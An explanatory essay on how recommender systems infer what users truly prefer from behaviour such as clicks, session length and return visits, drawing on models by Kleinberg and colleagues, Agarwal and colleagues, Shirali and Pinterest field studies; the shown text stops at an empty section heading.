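# Which behavioural measures reveal what users truly prefer

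## What it means to infer a preference from behaviour

To infer a preference from behaviour is to work out what people want from what they do. A party host does this when refilling a bowl of potato chips that a guest has emptied. Online platforms do it on a far larger scale with recommender systems, software that picks which video, post or product a user sees next. These systems learn from records of what users clicked, watched, bought or rated. Any such recorded action, or feature of an action, is a behavioural measure. Measures that concern content, such as clicks, viewing time, replies, shares and the length of a visit, are usually called engagement.

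A party guest who finishes a bowl of chips may have loved them and want more, or he may be hoping that somebody will put the bowl out of reach. The host can't tell which from the empty bowl. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model of online platforms, and adds that the answer may depend on the food. A guest who finishes a bowl of salad probably would like another. The answer also depends on the guest, since some people cannot leave nuts alone and others can. If the host refills the bowl for a guest who wanted to stop, the guest eats even more.

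In his Nobel lecture, published by Chicago Booth, the economist Richard Thaler describes putting out cashews before a dinner for fellow economists when he was a graduate student. They quickly ate half the bowl, and when he took the rest away to the kitchen, they thanked him. Then they began to argue about why they were pleased, because a basic axiom of economics holds that an extra option can never hurt, since one can always turn it down. Someone who knew only how many cashews they had eaten would have inferred that they wanted more and brought more out.

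### Revealed preference

Economists call the host's reasoning revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they prefer. It goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938. Earlier economists had explained what people buy by the pleasure they expect from it, which no observer can see. By the 1930s many had given up amounts of pleasure and kept only rankings (this buyer likes tea better than coffee, by no stated amount), but a ranking was still in the buyer's mind. Samuelson proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), and defining preference by choice alone. Hands's *The Road to Rationalization* explains the core rule, which is that choices must be consistent. Someone who chooses A when B is available reveals a preference for A over B, and should then choose B only when A is not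 available.

Most economists did not fully adopt Samuelson's view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychological reading of preference as a person's evaluation now seems to dominate in both economics and psychology. If preference is choice, the guest cannot eat a chip he would rather not eat, and the host cannot be mistaken. It makes sense to ask how well choices reveal preference, and which choices reveal it best, only if preference is a state of mind for which choice is evidence.

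Platforms rely on the evidential version because they constantly have to decide what to put at the top of a feed, or which of two designs to keep after a trial. Asking users each time would be slow and expensive, whereas clicks and viewing times are recorded automatically. Engineers usually collect a user's past interactions, fit a model that predicts which new items the user will interact with, and rank the items by that prediction. If choices reveal preferences, the ranking puts what the user wants most at the top, and more accurate predictions serve the user better.

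Many users nonetheless seem to regret the time they spend this way. The common explanation is that platforms earn money from attention and so take more of it than users would like to give. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan think the problem could arise even without that motive. In their formal model of session length, a platform designed only to serve its users' welfare could still make them worse off by using their engagement to infer what they want. They also point to randomised experiments in which people who stayed off social media were no less happy, and some of them happier. Those experiments are consistent with the argument, but they have other possible explanations. People might, on full reflection, want to follow the news even though reading it makes them less happy.

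Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that establishing what someone prefers requires "introspection and discussion" as well as observing their choices. *Recommended Selves* (2026) applies this to recommender systems. A person who watched one video and skipped another may have preferred the first, or may have no preference between the two kinds of video and have watched the first only because it was eye-catching. A system that has only the viewing record cannot tell these cases apart.

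### System 1 and System 2

A person can choose something he does not want only if his choices have more than one source. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan assume two, an impulsive, short-sighted System 1 and a thoughtful, forward-looking System 2. At the party, System 2 has a target number of chips, possibly zero, while System 1 takes the next chip no matter how many the person has already eaten. Thaler had built a similar model with Hersh Shefrin, in which a far-sighted "planner" tries to restrain a "doer" who cares only about present pleasure.

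The 2022 model borrows little from psychology besides its labels, as the paper acknowledges, and it uses those because they are evocative. The full psychological theory claims much more. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) lists the attributes that psychologists have attached to the two kinds of thinking. One is supposedly fast, nonconscious, associative and prone to bias, and the other slow, conscious, rule-based and usually correct. Some theorists add that the two are separate brain systems, one evolutionarily old and the other new.

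Evans and Stanovich defend a distinction between two types of process but reject many of the features usually attributed to the two types. Stanovich introduced the terms System 1 and System 2 in 1999, but both men later dropped them because the terms suggest that the brain has exactly two systems, when the fast side is a collection of systems. They define reflective thinking as thinking that draws on working memory and lets a person reason about hypothetical situations. Intuitive processes run on their own without drawing on working memory, and are typically fast, though speed does not define them. The fallacies Evans and Stanovich name include the beliefs that fast thinking must be intuitive and that intuition is always to blame for errors.

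A quick click need not be impulsive, and people who act without thinking may still be doing what they want. Someone who opens the same newspaper every morning out of habit may be doing what she would choose if she thought about it. Automatic behaviour is mostly useful, and it can beat deliberation in familiar settings where people have had practice, as Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *The Inversion Problem*. Behaviour misleads an observer when people act on impulses that conflict with what they would choose on reflection.

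The two-part model withstands most of psychologists' criticisms of dual-process theories because it assumes only that some choices ignore the future. But because it assumes so little, its labels don't help in sorting actual clicks. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) claims that behavioural signals, especially high-volume ones, disproportionately reflect System 1. That may well be true on average, but an engineer can't use it to determine whether a return visit is better evidence than a share.

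In their model, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also treat System 2's preferences as the person's "actual" preferences and System 1 as what interferes with them. They adopt this as a point of view and do not claim it as a finding.

### The inversion problem

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues use the term "inversion problem" for a task whose goal is to learn a mental state that the data do not record, which analysts must infer from behaviour. In a pure prediction problem, the goal is only to predict the behaviour itself. They argue that builders of algorithms keep treating inversion problems as prediction problems.

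They explain the idea with sonar. A submarine commander wants to know what surrounds her vessel, but she has only a list of how long each pulse of sound took to come back. To turn those times into distances, she needs the speed of sound in water, which varies with temperature, pressure and salinity. Many distances together give her a rough picture of what is out there. She has run a known physical process in reverse. Data about people, they argue, need the same treatment, but the need is easier to miss because a click looks like a direct record of what someone wants.

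Their other main example involves error rather than temptation. Suppose a developer wants software that reads x-rays. The physical truth about each patient is rarely available, so the developer trains a model to predict radiologists' diagnoses and tests it against their diagnoses of new x-rays. But the developer is really interested in the radiologist's expertise, and any given diagnosis may fall short of it. The paper cites Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019) for the estimate that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. The radiologist may also neglect how rare a condition is, or feel that a sick patient is due after a run of healthy ones. A model that predicts her diagnoses faithfully will reproduce these errors along with her skill. To the authors' knowledge, developers typically do not record how many hours the radiologist had worked, so nobody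 could correct for her tiredness later.

The paper suggests that problems where behaviour doesn't transparently show a mental state may outnumber pure prediction problems, perhaps by a lot, because it was hard to think of cases where behaviour does. This is weak evidence, since psychologists publish on the occasions when people act against their own judgement, not on ordinary ones such as a shopper wanting milk and buying it. The paper's own imaginary example, a "smart pantry" that learns what a household eats and reorders it, works perfectly for milk. It fails on Doritos because it orders large bags, when the owner had been buying small ones on purpose.

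### Why more data does not settle the matter

Collecting more clicks, the natural remedy in machine learning, does not show how many of them reflect what a user prefers. Suppose that a user clicks on 60 of every 100 headlines about celebrity quarrels. She might, on reflection, choose to read 50 of them and click on the other 10 by impulse, or she might equally choose 10 and click on the other 50 by impulse. A platform that logs a million headlines instead of a hundred will measure the 60% very precisely and predict her next click about as well as anyone could, but it still can't tell which of these is true, because both would produce the same record.

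Thaler credits Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky with seeing that people's errors are predictable and tend in one direction, so averaging does not remove them. If the errors were random, and people clicked on things they did not want as often as they passed over things they did want, the errors would cancel out in a large sample, and economists could keep their existing models and add an error term.

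Testing a model against more behaviour does not expose errors in the behaviour it learned from. Baseball is a rare case where we can see such errors directly, but only because the rulebook defines the strike zone, as a rectangle. The zone that umpires actually call is a shorter, wider, irregular oval. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues imagine a robot umpire trained on human calls. With more calls, it would learn the oval more precisely and score better on every test that used human calls as the answer key.

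Other kinds of data would still help, such as a record of the radiologist's hours or a survey asking a few thousand users which posts they were glad to have seen. The paper recommends collecting this kind of data on a small scale to learn how behaviour relates to the mental state, then using the results to interpret the larger logs.

There is no rulebook for preferences, so a footnote to the essay defines them as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. The same footnote concedes that we "cannot ever hope to measure true preferences" and questions what measuring them might even mean. The essay therefore deals with two kinds of preference. The true preference is what a person really wants, and it stays out of reach (some writers doubt that it exists at all). The deliberate preference is a working stand-in that researchers can at least approach, by giving people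 time, asking them in a calm moment, or looking at choices they made with care. The sonar comparison fails here, because a commander can send a diver to check whether the rock is where the instrument puts it, but a researcher who claims that one behaviour is better evidence of preference than another can check the claim only against other imperfect signs of what the person would deliberately choose.

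### Who does which part of the work

Platforms record many behaviours, some less automatic than others. Clicking on an article may take hardly any thought, while reading it to the end or writing a comment may take more. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues therefore propose using behavioural science to identify which measures carry more information about what the user values, then using computation to work out how to weigh them. For the weighting, they refer to a procedure by Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), which uses one behaviour whose link to value the researchers assume they know to interpret all the recorded behaviours.

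Inferring preferences from behaviour takes both machine learning and psychology. An algorithm can find that clicks and comments diverge for a certain kind of post, but the divergence doesn't show which is closer to what the user wants. Psychologists can often say which, but seldom by how much. Their findings mostly give the direction of an effect, such as that people rely more on stereotypes when they act automatically, while an algorithm needs its size. Putting more weight on the less impulsive measures is not enough, since even the least impulsive measure on record may still be somewhat impulsive. Going further takes an explicit model of how the bias shrinks as deliberation increases, and the authors knew of no formal technique that combined psychology and machine learning in this way.

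Inferring preferences from behaviour can be useful even with an incomplete model of how people choose. People click on search results near the top of the page more often than on those below, even when a lower result answers the query better, because many stop looking once they find something adequate. Researchers measured this position bias by tracking readers' eyes. Engineers then improved search by building ranking algorithms that give less weight to clicks on top results, with the size of the correction based on measurements of the bias.

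Inferring a preference from behaviour is different from optimising several objectives at once, which engineers do routinely. A navigation program may look for a route that is both short and fuel-efficient. It has figures for distance and fuel, so it only has to settle how much of one to give up for the other. A platform that balances clicks, comments and viewing time is likewise trading off quantities it has already measured, and if impulse inflates all three, it inflates the combined score as well. In code, inference and optimisation can look identical. A formula that gives clicks a weight of 0.2 and comments a weight of 0.8 might express a company's wish for livelier discussion, in which case the company may set the weights as it likes. The same weights might instead express an estimate that a comment gives four times as much evidence as a click of what the user would deliberately choose,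 and that estimate can be wrong.

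## What session length and return visits reveal

Session length is how much a person consumes in one visit to a platform, counted in minutes or items. It corresponds to the number of chips gone from the bowl, and platforms have it for every visit. In their 2022 paper, Kleinberg and colleagues turned the party story into a model with four numbers. The model can be used to work out when longer sessions are good for the user, when they are bad, and which other records would help a platform tell the difference. Other researchers have since built a method on one such record, whether people come back.

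### A model of one visit

The user in the model scrolls through a stream of items, such as posts or short videos. Four numbers describe the visit:

- p is the chance that an item appeals to System 1. When it does, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The paper calls this moreishness.
- q is the chance, after each item, that System 2 still wants more. The paper calls this span.
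- v is the average value of an item to System 2 while it still wants more.
- W is the value to System 2 of whatever the user would otherwise have done in the time that an item takes.

A visit starts with a wanted stretch, which ends when System 2 has had enough. It lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings an average net gain of v − W. System 2 would then like to leave, but it can do so only after an item that does not appeal to System 1. Until then the user keeps scrolling. This overrun averages p/(1 − p) items, and each of them costs W, because the user gets nothing from it and could have been doing something else. For a user who visits, adding the wanted stretch and the overrun gives:

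expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to visit, taking the likely overrun into account. If expected utility is below zero, the user stays away. The platform observes the length of each visit but not its utility.

If v = 3 and W = 1, an item the user wants is worth three times the alternative. With q = 1/2 and p = 0, the user views 2 items on average and gains 4. If the platform then changes its feed and the average rises to 3 items, that figure alone doesn't show whether the user is better off. The user's gain falls to 3 if the new feed is more moreish (p rises from 0 to 1/2 and q stays at 1/2), but rises to 6 if the feed holds the user's real interest for longer (q rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and p stays at 0).

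Using the full distribution of session lengths instead of the average doesn't solve the problem. In this model, swapping the values of p and q leaves the probability of every session length unchanged. For example, a feed with q = 2/3 and p = 1/2 and a feed with q = 1/2 and p = 2/3 both give sessions that average 4 items, with the same distribution of lengths, but the user gains 5 from one feed and 2 from the other.

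If the platform raises p while q stays at 1/2, sessions get longer and the user gains less. At p = 0.8 the average session is 6 items long and the gain is 0. Above that, the user quits and session length drops to 0. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero gain. A platform that tunes its feed for length would see sessions grow steadily until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users.

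In this simplified model, all items come from the same pool, the platform does not adjust the feed during a visit, and users can judge in advance how much they will gain from a visit. System 2 also loses interest all at once, which is unrealistic. In an appendix, Kleinberg and colleagues instead use a value that shrinks steadily from item to item, and the user behaves in much the same way, leaving at the first opportunity after a certain point. The model's more serious omission is habit. Past visits do not change what the user wants later, so moreishness is narrower than addiction.

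### When longer sessions are better sessions

If p is zero and v is fixed, anything that lengthens sessions also makes the user better off. Platforms implicitly assume this case. A p above zero can still be better for the user, though, because content that appeals to System 1 is often more enjoyable for System 2 as well. Suppose that value rises with moreishness, so that v = 3 + p, with q = 1/2 and W = 1 as before. The user's gain then rises from 4 at p = 0 to about 4.17 at p = 0.29, before falling to zero at about p = 0.85, while session length rises throughout. A platform that started at p = 0.1 and maximised session length would at first help its users, but it could not tell from session length when it had stopped helping them.

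Which of these situations a platform is in depends on the range of content it could show. Kleinberg and colleagues call this range, described by its values of p, q and v, a content manifold. Their main theorem compares the feed in that range that gives the longest sessions with the feed that gives users the most utility. If the two feeds really differ, in that each beats the other on its own measure, then at least one of these holds:

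- The longest-session feed is more moreish (higher p).
- The longest-session feed has a longer span but a lower value per item (higher q and lower v).

The chip bowl is an example of moreishness. The combination of long span and low value, by contrast, involves no impulse. The paper's example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Someone who wants to fix a tap has good reason to watch the whole series if the answer is spread across it. A padded feed with q = 0.8, v = 1.5 and p = 0 gives sessions of 5 items and a gain of 2.5, compared with 2 items and a gain of 4 for the original feed. A measure can therefore mislead even when every action behind it is deliberate, and filtering out impulsive behaviour would not prevent this.

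Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, maximising session length leaves the user only slightly worse off. Suppose that p never exceeds 0.05, that all average values lie within 0.1 of 3, and that the best feed for the user gives sessions of 2 items. Their bound then limits the loss to about 0.56, compared with a gain of roughly 4. But a platform can't check these conditions from its engagement data, because they concern p and v, which it does not observe.

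### Numbers of users and satisfaction

In this model, System 2 decides whether to visit, so the number of people who visit provides information that session length doesn't. A person visits if the total value of the wanted items, averaged over all the items viewed, is at least W, which is higher for people who have better things to do. The table shows how many of 300 potential users would visit each of the feeds discussed so far if their values of W were spread evenly between 0 and 3.

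| Feed | p | q | v | Average length | Gain if W = 1 | Visitors out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1/2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 300 |
| More moreish | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 200 |
| Longer span | 0 | 2/3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 300 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 1/2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 100 |
| Padded | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 150 |

The two feeds with an average length of 3 can now be told apart, because the moreish one has lost a third of its users. The number of users also shows the problem with the padded feed. A platform that looked only at the people who still visited would see sessions three times as long on the very moreish feed as on the original, and would miss the 200 users who had left. Total viewing, which Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest tracking, is less useful in this example, because it is 600 items on the original feed and on both moreish ones, and rises to 750 on the padded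 feed.

Users come and go for many reasons, so a fall in their numbers is weak evidence against the new feed. A better test is to show the feed to a random group and compare how often that group visits with how often everyone else does. The trial also has to run long enough for people to give up on the feed, which may take far longer than a change in session length takes to appear.

A platform could also ask a sample of users how worthwhile each visit was and plot the answers against the visit's length. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, satisfaction eventually rises with length if q is larger than p, because very long visits are then mostly wanted stretches, and eventually falls if p is larger than q, because they are then mostly overrun. The pattern in shorter visits depends on whether v is more than twice W. The factor of two comes from the case where p = q. An extra item is then equally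 likely to lengthen the wanted stretch or the overrun, so on average it adds v/2 to satisfaction and subtracts W.

On the very moreish feed (p = 0.8, q = 1/2), average satisfaction is 2 for visits of one item, peaks at about 2.15 for visits of two, and has fallen below zero by visits of eight. A platform that found this rise and fall could conclude that its content was valuable but hard to stop consuming, and might help users stop sooner.

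An upward slope is harder to interpret. With p and q both at 1/2, satisfaction rises by half a unit for every extra item, even though an average visit includes one item of overrun. On the feed with q = 2/3 and no moreishness, it rises by 2 units per item. A platform that checked only whether satisfaction rose with visit length would find no problem with either feed. To distinguish them, it would need to know how steep the slope should be, but it has no independent measure of v or W from which to work that out.

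A more direct check is to ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare this with how long they did stay. In the model, the difference is the overrun, p/(1 − p), which determines p. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making the overrun a target. People who never visit have no overrun, and where moreish content is also more valuable, the feed with the least overrun isn't the best for users.

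### Breaks and autoplay as tests

Some platforms let users add break reminders to their feeds. In the model, a break is an item with hardly any moreishness, little value and a long span, because a reminder does not satisfy the user's appetite for videos. It gives System 2 a chance to leave. Users who still want more will carry on, while those who were staying only because of System 1 will tend to leave. How users react to breaks can therefore be used to test how moreish the content is.

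Kleinberg and colleagues show that a mixture of items behaves like a feed with the average p, q and v of its parts, so the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that one item in five, at random, is a break that is worth nothing, takes as long as any other item and never appeals to System 1 or satisfies System 2. On the very moreish feed, the user's gain rises from 0 to about 1.7, and the number of real items viewed falls from 6 to about 3.4. On the original feed, where p is zero, the user still views 2 real items, but the time spent on the breaks lowers the gain from 4 to 3.5.

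Autoplay, which starts the next video unless the user intervenes, should have the opposite effect, because it makes System 2 less likely to regain control. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a platform where autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of educational science videos. The platform could reasonably infer that the gossip is more moreish and give less weight to time spent on it. Posts embedded in other sites offer a similar comparison, since people come across them without having decided to visit the platform. If a kind of content gets much of its traffic that way, people may not choose to look for it.

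System 1 can still influence users when autoplay is off, because the platform then usually shows a page of suggestions, and any of the thumbnails may be tempting. If each has a 20% chance of appealing to System 1, the chance that at least one does is 67% with five suggestions and 89% with ten. Kleinberg and colleagues find that a platform maximising engagement will tend to offer more suggestions than is best for the user. They also construct an exception in which users wary of being drawn in become choosier about when to stay.

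These tests depend on knowing what a break or autoplay does to p, q and v. According to the paper, the data alone cannot show this. Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, model breaks differently. They assume that good recommendations make people use a platform more, but that use gradually exhausts their interest and a break lets it recover. They treat interest as the prey in ecologists' predator-prey equations, where predators that hunt too much run out of food.

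In their model, breaks increase the long-run rate of use if recommendations, when the user is fully interested, raise the rate of use more than twice as fast as it declines by itself. So far they have tested the method only on simulated users built from two real datasets.

If Saig and Rosenfeld are right, someone who leaves at a break may be tired of something she values. Later behaviour doesn't easily separate this account from the 2022 model, because both predict that well-timed breaks will bring people back more. In the 2022 model, this is because people who gain more from each visit are more willing to visit. Leaving at a break is decent evidence that the person had had enough for the moment, but weaker evidence that she had been scrolling on impulse.

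### Why return visits might be more deliberate

A user who comes back the next day has had a night to think about it, so a return visit looks more like a decision than continuing to scroll does. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), from Meta's research laboratory, develops this idea. It proposes using the timing of return visits to infer what users value, and leaving clicks, likes and viewing time out of the estimate of each user's tastes.

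Agarwal and colleagues had two complaints about the 2022 model. First, its users either visit or quit, so the platform may learn that its feed has become too moreish only after a user has gone. Real users visit more or less often, and a change in frequency could serve as an earlier warning. Second, the model assumes that System 2 alone decides whether to visit. In their view, people also return on impulse, a System 1 response, as when they quickly pick up the phone to check for notifications.

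Their solution relies on timing. They assume that a moreish session makes the user want to come back soon, but that this pull fades quickly, while a worthwhile session has a weaker and longer-lasting pull. To express this they use a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. The rate at which a user tends to arrive at time t is:

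λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

The sum runs over the user's earlier visits, each at time t′. The constant μ is the rate at which the user would arrive regardless of earlier visits. Each earlier visit is expected to trigger α₁ further visits through System 1 and α₂ through System 2. These effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂, and the model requires β₁ to be larger.

The simulations use β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. If a session triggers a quarter of a visit on average through each system, the System 1 pull is four times as strong as the System 2 pull immediately afterwards. The two are equal after about 0.46 units of time, and after one full unit the System 2 pull is about five times as strong. A return is thus mostly a sign of impulse if it comes quickly and of value if it comes later.

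The values of α₁ and α₂ depend on what the user saw. Agarwal and colleagues describe each item by a list of numbers, called features, and average these over a session. They give each user two lists of tastes, one for moreishness and one for utility. The better the session's average matches the moreishness list, the higher α₁ is, and α₂ depends on the utility list in the same way. Once the platform has estimated a user's utility list, it can rank items by how well they match it.

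Their main theoretical result is that the two lists can be recovered from the record of visits. Only one set of values produces a given pattern of arrivals, and the standard method of fitting, maximum likelihood, gets closer to it as the record grows. This needs several conditions:

- The decay rates β₁ and β₂ differ.
- The platform already knows the features of every item.
- Sessions vary enough to cover every dimension of taste.
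- During at least one interval of time, the user would see the same items whenever she arrived.
- What a session contains does not depend on when the user visited before.

The last of these may be hard to meet, because a recommender that learns from each visit shows different things to people who have visited at different times.

The tests all used artificial data generated from the model itself, with 1,000 items and one simulated user. The method recovered the two lists of tastes, and the error shrank as the data grew. The error in both lists was very high when the decay rates were equal and fell sharply as the rates moved apart. Agarwal and colleagues also compared ranking by the estimated utility list with ranking by the sum of the two lists, a stand-in for engagement. Ranking by utility achieved the highest utility possible in the set-up, while ranking by the sum achieved little more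 than half of it once the two lists pointed even slightly in opposite directions.

These results show that the mathematics works if people behave as the model assumes. The amount of data is also a concern. The test of decay rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, or about a million visits by one person. At ten visits a day, that would take 280 years. The paper suggests pooling the records of similar users, which would help only if those users have similar tastes.

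### Habit and notifications

The theorem shows that a fast-fading pull and a slow-fading pull can be told apart, but the claim that the slow one reflects what the user values rests on the assumption that impulse fades faster. Habit is an obvious case in which it may not. Someone who has opened an app at breakfast every day for a year will probably keep opening it for some time after the content gets worse, and the method would attribute her slow, steady pattern of visits to System 2. If the pull of habit outlasted the pull of real value, the method would label habit as value and value as impulse, and would recommend the content that best maintained the habit.

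Agarwal and colleagues do not model long-term addictive behaviour, in which a user's visits may have little to do with her experience on the platform. They concede that people may keep returning while their long-term goals go unmet. Kleinberg and colleagues also leave habit formation to future work, noting evidence that it may play a large part in overconsumption.

Users may still want the visits they make out of habit, but a habitual return is weak evidence of whether the previous day's content was good. A platform would need a separate measure of how habitual a visit was to decide how much weight to give it.

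Notifications cause a different problem because the platform decides when to send them. If an app sent a reminder the day after every session and some people opened it without thinking, those visits would be impulsive, but the method would count them towards value because they came a day later. Agarwal and colleagues suggest letting μ vary over time to allow for seasons and times of day. A platform could also let μ vary with its own notifications, since it knows when it sent them. A cleaner approach would be to withhold notifications from a random group of users and see who returns. An unprompted return after several days is better evidence of a deliberate choice than a tap on an alert, though habit can produce it too.

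Agarwal and colleagues say that their model has not been tested in a real-world setting. They expect it to be a better guide than engagement on average, because other studies have found that people tend to stay with services they find useful. This seems reasonable when the method is used to learn from return visits, but less so once a platform starts to maximise them. Agarwal and colleagues warn that one way to increase the number of daily users is to make every session so moreish that System 1 keeps bringing people back.

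### Evidence from Pinterest

Field data on return visits come mainly from the platforms. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviours that precede lasting use of Pinterest, where people browse images called Pins and save the ones they like. Among people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, about 4% were active on at least three days in each of the next two, and the researchers tried to predict which ones.

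Which behaviours predicted lasting return depended on how the engineers counted them. When they ranked a day's activity against the user's own history, nearly every behaviour did, including clicking on Pins and browsing lightly across many topics. But people who see more Pins also click more. When the engineers divided each count by the number of Pins the person had seen and compared the result with that person's recent norm, clicks and light browsing predicted a lower chance of lasting return. Saving Pins, following one Pin to others like it, and exploring several topics in depth still predicted a higher one.

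This fits the idea that some actions carry more information than others, and it suggests that raw counts can hide the difference. It is not strong evidence about any one user, because the model scored only 0.65 to 0.70 at distinguishing people who became regular users from those who did not, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The recent norm is also unreliable, because someone active on at most one day a week has at most two active days in the previous fortnight to calculate it from.

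Wang and colleagues also found that users with longer sessions came back sooner. This held at all nine cutoffs they used to separate longer from shorter sessions, which ranged from 2 to 38 minutes. The typical difference was 2.2 hours with a 5-minute cutoff and 2.7 hours with a 20-minute cutoff. This appears to support session length as a measure of preference, since in the 2022 model a visit made long by moreishness should put people off coming back.

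Wang and colleagues note that their finding is observational, so keen users may both stay longer and return sooner without either causing the other. Agarwal and colleagues would expect users to come back a few hours earlier after a moreish session as well as a good one. Activity over the following two weeks is closer to what their theory counts as deliberate, but it could also reflect habit.

Experiments at Pinterest show that recommendations affect whether people come back. Wang and colleagues added the behaviours they had identified to the site's ranking models and report gains in engagement and retention in randomised trials. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes an earlier two-month Pinterest trial with about 12 million users in each group. Clicks that counted as revisits rose by 0.95% to 1.42%, and the effect was larger over seven days than within the same day.

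Randomisation deals with the problem of keen users by spreading them evenly between the two groups. But both trials measured only behaviour, so we can't tell from them whether people would have chosen the extra returns on reflection. To find out, we would have to compare the returns with another kind of evidence, such as what the same users said about their visits.

### What it costs to steer by holding back

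People also try to train their feeds, for example by scrolling past a video they would enjoy so that the platform won't show them more like it. A skip can therefore be a deliberate signal to the platform. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks when sending such a signal is worth the effort.

In this model, System 2 decides whether to engage with an item, and System 1 decides how long the engagement lasts. The algorithm maximises engagement. One of Shirali's examples is a person who puts on music while working. Calm music suits her best, but songs by a singer she likes hold her attention for longer and distract her. If she always plays those songs when they come up, the algorithm gains nothing by offering anything else. If the singer keeps her listening for ten minutes and calm music for five, she has to turn the singer down more than half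 the time before offering calm music produces more engagement.

Each refusal costs her something, because she would have enjoyed the song a little. Whether she accepts the cost depends on how far ahead she looks. In the hardest case, where the tastes of other users push the algorithm towards the tempting content, she will hold back only if her horizon, measured in recommendations, is longer than:

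r(b)/(r(b) − r(a))

Here r(b) is her reward from the content that suits her and r(a) is her reward from the tempting content. If calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8, she must look more than 5 recommendations ahead to turn the singer down. If the singer is worth 9, she must look more than 10 ahead. A user with a shorter horizon engages with everything, and as Shirali puts it, the algorithm has then aligned her to its own goal. Her record looks the same as that of someone who prefers the singer. A more patient user turns down songs that she likes, so her record understates how much she likes them.

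The same session length can also mean different things for the same person at different times. The fan may want to hear the singer all evening once her work is done. Shirali makes a similar point about chatbots that charge for each call. A student may need a long conversation, while an engineer with a quick question would prefer a short one.

Steering is easier if the user can, with slight effort, press a button to show that she is not interested. In the music example, with rewards of 10 and 8 and an effort penalty of 1, the horizon she needs falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5. She can also keep listening to the singer nearly half the time, because she can show the algorithm what kind of user she is by pressing the button instead of refusing. Pressing the button is not enjoyable in itself, so she has little reason to do it on impulse, which makes it a more informative measure than a skip.

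Shirali's results are theorems that assume users know exactly what they would enjoy and the algorithm already has a model of how each type of user behaves. Real steering is likely to be harder, since people have to guess how the algorithm will interpret a skipped video. *Compass* (2026) presents a system that builds reflection into everyday scrolling, so users don't have to set their preferences once and for all. After a user study, its developers concluded that such interactions can meaningfully narrow the gap between an engagement-based feed and what people want on reflection.

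## How automatic a behaviour is

A user may decide to have a long session or return quickly, or may do either with hardly any thought. Psychologists use the term automaticity for the degree to which an action happens without intention, awareness, effort or control. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) retell the example of a professor who tries to enter his office building by the door he has used for years, although he knows that renovations have closed it. When he realises his mistake, he heads for an open door. Anyone who inferred his wishes from his first few steps would get them wrong.

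In their essay on the inversion problem, Kleinberg and colleagues hope to use automaticity to decide which of a platform's records to trust more. This requires a way to measure automaticity.

### Four features of an automatic action

In 1994 the psychologist John Bargh split automaticity into four features: awareness, intention, efficiency and control. Someone lacks awareness if she doesn't know what prompted her action, and lacks intention if she never meant to start it. An efficient action takes so little attention that she can do it while busy with something else. She lacks control if she can't stop or change the action once it starts. The professor meant to go to his office but not to use that door, and he regained control as soon as he noticed.

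The simplest way to measure automaticity is to ask people about their behaviour. In the Self-Report Behavioural Automaticity Index, which Benjamin Gardner and colleagues published in 2012, people rate how far they agree with four statements about a behaviour: that they do it automatically, do it without thinking, do it without having to consciously remember, and start it before they realise they are doing it. The index gives a single score for a habit such as cycling to work, so it doesn't separate Bargh's four features.

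Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, surveyed 300 people, asking about each feature separately for two things Facebook users do: reacting to a friend's post in the News Feed, and adding a friend from People You May Know, the site's list of suggested friends. The table pairs their questions, paraphrased, with the kind of experiment psychologists use for the same feature.

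| Feature | Survey question | Experimental test |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Do you have a good sense of what affects your decision to react? | Vary a detail that people don't mention, such as a name, and see whether their choices change |
| Intention | Do you start thinking about whether to react as soon as you see a post? | Tell people to ignore something and see whether it still affects them |
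| Efficiency | How much mental effort do you put into the decision? | Give people a second task, such as remembering a long number |
| Control | Can you resist the urge to react when you want to? | Ask people to hold back, or leave them too little time to do so |

Awareness is the hardest feature to measure by asking, since people can't report an influence they didn't notice. Experiments avoid this problem by comparing what people choose while remembering an eight-digit number with what they choose when they have nothing else on their minds. If the choices are the same, they take little attention. If the choices differ, slower thinking must normally play some part. Experiments can use time pressure in the same way, and Agan and colleagues expect stress to have a similar effect, because it also leaves people with less attention to spare.

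### Ranking clicks, reading and comments

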